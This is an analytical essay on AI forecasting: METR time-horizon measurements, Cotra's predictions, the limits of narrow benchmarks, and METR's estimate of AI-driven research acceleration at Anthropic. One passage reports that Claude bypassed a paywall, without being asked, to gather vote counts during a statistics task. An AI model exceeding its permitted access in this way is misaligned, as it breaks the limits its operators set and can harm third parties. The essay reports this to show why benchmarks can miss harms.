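On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI agent would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra predicted 24 because growth might have sped up. She put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

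Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within seven weeks she considered this much too low. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results in February, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 16 months of progress at the growth rate METR had measured since 2023.

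The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks the model couldn't do. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR estimates a model's limit from both the tasks the model can do and the tasks it can't, so five unsolved tasks gave little indication of how much further the model could go. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed publicly that the estimate was very noisy.

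The choice of curve added more uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would reduce 12 hours to about 8. Lewis describes how changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed actually lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve then falls more steeply and crosses 50% sooner. Near the ceiling, an ordinary score flattens out, but a time horizon becomes unstable and can be wrong in either direction.

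Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and relied more on the 14 long tasks that the model had solved, and on reports that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler. With ten months left, she thought it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could create tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long.

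On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's January median and most of her likely range lay above that limit, so the test that had prompted her forecast could no longer have shown whether it was right.

METR had already made an estimate more precise by adding harder tasks. In January, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reported that its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, but the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. In November, it added longer tasks again and found that the best models could complete work that takes a person about a week. Horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, so the limit in the spring had been in the test rather than in the models.

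If a work week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result was above Cotra's January median and near her 80th percentile. Her March guess of over 100 hours looks too high, although the year has a few weeks left and the new tasks may differ from the old ones in more than length. The 14 solved tasks gave her good reason to expect more than 24 hours, but she could not tell from them how much more because the test had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

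## How far does the speech comparison hold, and how should forecasts be adjusted?

The history of speech recognition suggests a simple argument about AI forecasts:

1. Speech recognition scores overstated performance in real use because the tests were narrow.
2. Tests of AI agents and AI reasoning are narrow in similar ways.
3. Therefore, forecasts from those tests will overstate what AI does in real use.

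The first two statements are mostly true, but the third doesn't follow from them. It assumes that a narrow test misleads people about AI in the same way as it did about speech recognisers. It is also about forecasts, while the first two are about scores. A score describes a system today, while a forecast also depends on how fast the system improves. The MATH forecasters of 2021 knew the current score and still predicted far too little progress. A forecast can therefore be too low even when it is based on a score that overstates what the system can do.

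### How good are the premises?

The first premise needs qualifying, because AT&T's operator service worked about as well as its trials suggested. The record supports the weaker premise that scores overstate performance to the extent that real use differs from the test. Forecasters still have to find out how much they differ.

The second premise is true, but AI tests leave out different things than speech tests do. A speech test may exclude noise or strong accents, but the job is always to write down the words. Tests of AI agents often exclude parts of the job itself, such as working out what a client wants or deciding whether a result is good enough. Training on more varied recordings considerably reduced the problems with noise and accents. The equivalent for judgement is much less clear, as people often disagree about the right answer. In this respect, forecasts based on the speech comparison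 may be too optimistic about AI.

### Differences that weaken the comparison

In the 1990s, research teams tuned a recogniser to each test, so a good score on one did little to predict scores on the others. AI companies now run one general model on dozens of tests, so a forecaster can check whether an improvement shows up on many of them. This gives some protection against mistaking a narrow gain for a broad one, but it is far from complete, because OpenAI's agents did much better on some kinds of research task than on others.

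Researchers also replace AI tests much faster than they replaced the Switchboard and CallHome calls, so methods have less time to become fitted to one test. But frequent replacement makes it harder to follow a single trend over time. People usually choose new questions because current models fail them, which can make those models look worse than they are at ordinary work.

Agents can also check their work and try again, which recognisers usually can't. How much this helps depends on the check. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are good and pass, 30% are faulty but pass anyway, and 40% fail. If the attempts are independent and the agent keeps trying until one passes, its chance of ending with a good result rises from 30% to 50%, but so does its chance of ending with a faulty result that passed. With a proof checker, which rejects every faulty attempt, only the good results would increase.

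The last difference could matter most. Speech recognisers did little to improve later ones, apart from transcribing some training data. AI systems already help people build their successors, so progress could speed up in a way that we would not expect from any speech trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its methods. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have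 been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team was not unanimous. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to Epoch's index applies here too, because the amount of acceleration depends on the scale.

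The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the same graph could instead show a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.63 times as fast as before. Forecasters should not extrapolate a one-off jump, so this reading implies slower future progress than METR's does.

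METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

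Even with the unredacted report, forecasters could not be sure how much AI's broader ability has improved, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and considers the link between the two uncertain. The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development therefore comes largely from tests whose relation to real work is disputed.

The speed-up also shrinks on its way from a researcher's desk to a finished model. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a gain of roughly that size could produce only a doubling. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods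 have to supply all of the acceleration:

required speed-up in methods = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

If computing power accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements sooner.

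The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support, since Cotra chose simple assumptions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, the calculation explains how researchers can feel much faster while their company's progress only doubles. Even a doubling was more than some experts had expected; Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

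### Differences that strengthen it

The easiest tasks to test are also the easiest to train models on, so test scores can rise faster than performance on other work even if nobody trains on the test questions. Speech researchers had a milder version of this problem when they trained recognisers on recordings from the same corpus as the test.

An agent's failures can also do far more harm than a misheard word. When AT&T's machine misheard a caller, the caller could ask for an operator. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in its developer's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Agents can also do harm while completing a task. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to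 collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. A test that checked only the statistics would have counted that as a success.

The cost of failure affects how reliable an agent must be before anyone should use it unsupervised. If a success saves an amount b and a failure costs an amount c, delegating a task pays only when

chance of success > c / (b + c)

If a success saves $100 and a failure costs $100, the agent needs to succeed more than half the time to save money. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent needs to succeed more than 99% of the time. Two employers who agree that the same test score is accurate could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about using the agent.

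### Kapoor, Patel and Erdil

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat these tests with newer models. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar divide in METR's tests of judgement.

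Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat that delay as permanent, and ask how to speed up drug testing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

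Patel's argument starts from AI's success with well-defined problems in mathematics. He argues that AI's weakness at finding new questions matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. He therefore thinks the abilities AI has already shown are worth more in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, since other researchers had already worked on attention, one of its main ingredients.

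Patel is right that AI research has measurable goals, but its results are slower and more expensive to check than a proof. Testing a new training method takes an experiment, and a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Patel's next step, from AI research to every other field, also requires AI to do well where results are even harder to check. The history of speech recognition gives the most reason for caution about this step.

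Patel could still be right despite the rejected papers, because Kapoor and colleagues tested agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's acceleration seems to have come mainly from AI helping people. AI can help a company run many more useful experiments before any agent can write an acceptable paper.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate with other researchers that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives one reason to expect a slower transition. The Industrial Revolution depended on changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived, as well as on extra horsepower.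 Very capable AI would likewise be one of many changes.

Voice dialling fits this view, since accurate recognition alone did not give people a reason to use it. But Erdil's 2040 and Patel's 2030 are dates for different events. AI could match every expert by 2030, and people could still take another decade to automate most work.

### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

A forecaster with a particular use in mind doesn't have to settle these disputes first. Much of the adjustment comes from four steps:

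1. List what the test fixes. For a programming test, this might be a clear goal, a self-contained task and a program that can score the result.
2. Compare the list with the intended use. Looking through a month of past work is a reasonable way to estimate what share of it has the same features.
3. Measure a sample of real cases. Choose them at random, because people tend to hand over the tasks they expect an agent to do well, and have the people who would use the results judge them.
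4. Forecast the gap's own trend. Repeat the measurement with newer models, since performance in real use may improve faster or more slowly than the test score.

In a hypothetical example, suppose an agent passes 90% of the tasks on a test, and people find half of those passes acceptable. Suppose also that about 60% of a company's work resembles the test, and that the agent succeeds on 15% of the rest.

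| Kind of work | Share of work | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the test | 60% | 90% × 50% = 45% | 27 points |
| Other | 40% | 15% | 6 points |
| All | 100% | – | 33% |

The agent would succeed on about a third of the company's work rather than nine tenths. The assumption that half the passes are acceptable matches METR's study of merge rates, but METR (2025) found a much lower share on a small, earlier set of tasks. If people accepted only a tenth of the passes, overall success would be about 11%.

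In the same calculation, a perfect test score alone would raise overall success only from 33% to 36%. If people instead accepted three quarters of the passes rather than half, overall success would rise to about 47%. If only success on the other work improved, from 15% to 40%, the overall figure would reach 43%. Someone who watched only the test score would miss both of these larger gains.

The third step needs only a small sample. If 33% of 100 randomly chosen cases succeed, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is small enough to easily rule out a success rate of 90%.

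### A fixed ratio or a shrinking delay?

One of several ways to project the 33% figure forward is to assume that success in real work stays at a fixed fraction of the test score. That fraction is now about 37% (33/90), so even a perfect test score would mean only about 37% success at work.

Success at work may instead follow the test score after a delay. Suppose the best score on the same test was 33% two years ago and 60% one year ago. Success at work is then two years behind the test. If the delay stays at two years, success at work will reach 60% next year. If the delay shrinks to one year by then, success at work will reach 90%.

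| Assumption | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | 33% | at most 37% | at most 37% |
| Constant two-year delay | 33% | 60% | 90% |
| Delay shrinks to one year | 33% | 90% | at least 90% |

All three forecasts start from the same score and the same measured gap, but their figures for next year range from 37% to 90%. A second measurement after six months would help choose between them. If the test score rose evenly between the yearly figures and the delay shrinks steadily, the three forecasts for that point are at most 37%, about 46% and 60%. A sample of 100 cases could distinguish the lowest from the highest, but distinguishing 37% from 46% would take about 400.

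Speech recognition had both lasting gaps and temporary ones. The accent gap mostly persisted in newer recognisers, while machines closed the CallHome gap in about four years. At OpenAI, agents' success on real tasks rose quickly during 2026, so assuming a low fixed ceiling there would be risky.

For time horizons, a fixed ratio and a constant delay can be the same thing. If the horizons in tests and in real work both grow exponentially at the same rate, then

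delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the roughly 18-fold gap between GPT-6 Astra's test horizon and the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data amounts to a delay of about 15 months. If faster AI research halved the doubling time of both horizons, the delay would fall to about seven and a half months, although the gap would still be 18-fold.

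If the horizon in OpenAI's data kept doubling about every five months for a year while the test horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the ratio of the test horizon to the horizon in OpenAI's data would rise from 18 to about 34, and the delay would grow from 15 months to about 18. AI performance on real work would still improve quickly, with the horizon growing more than fivefold over the year.
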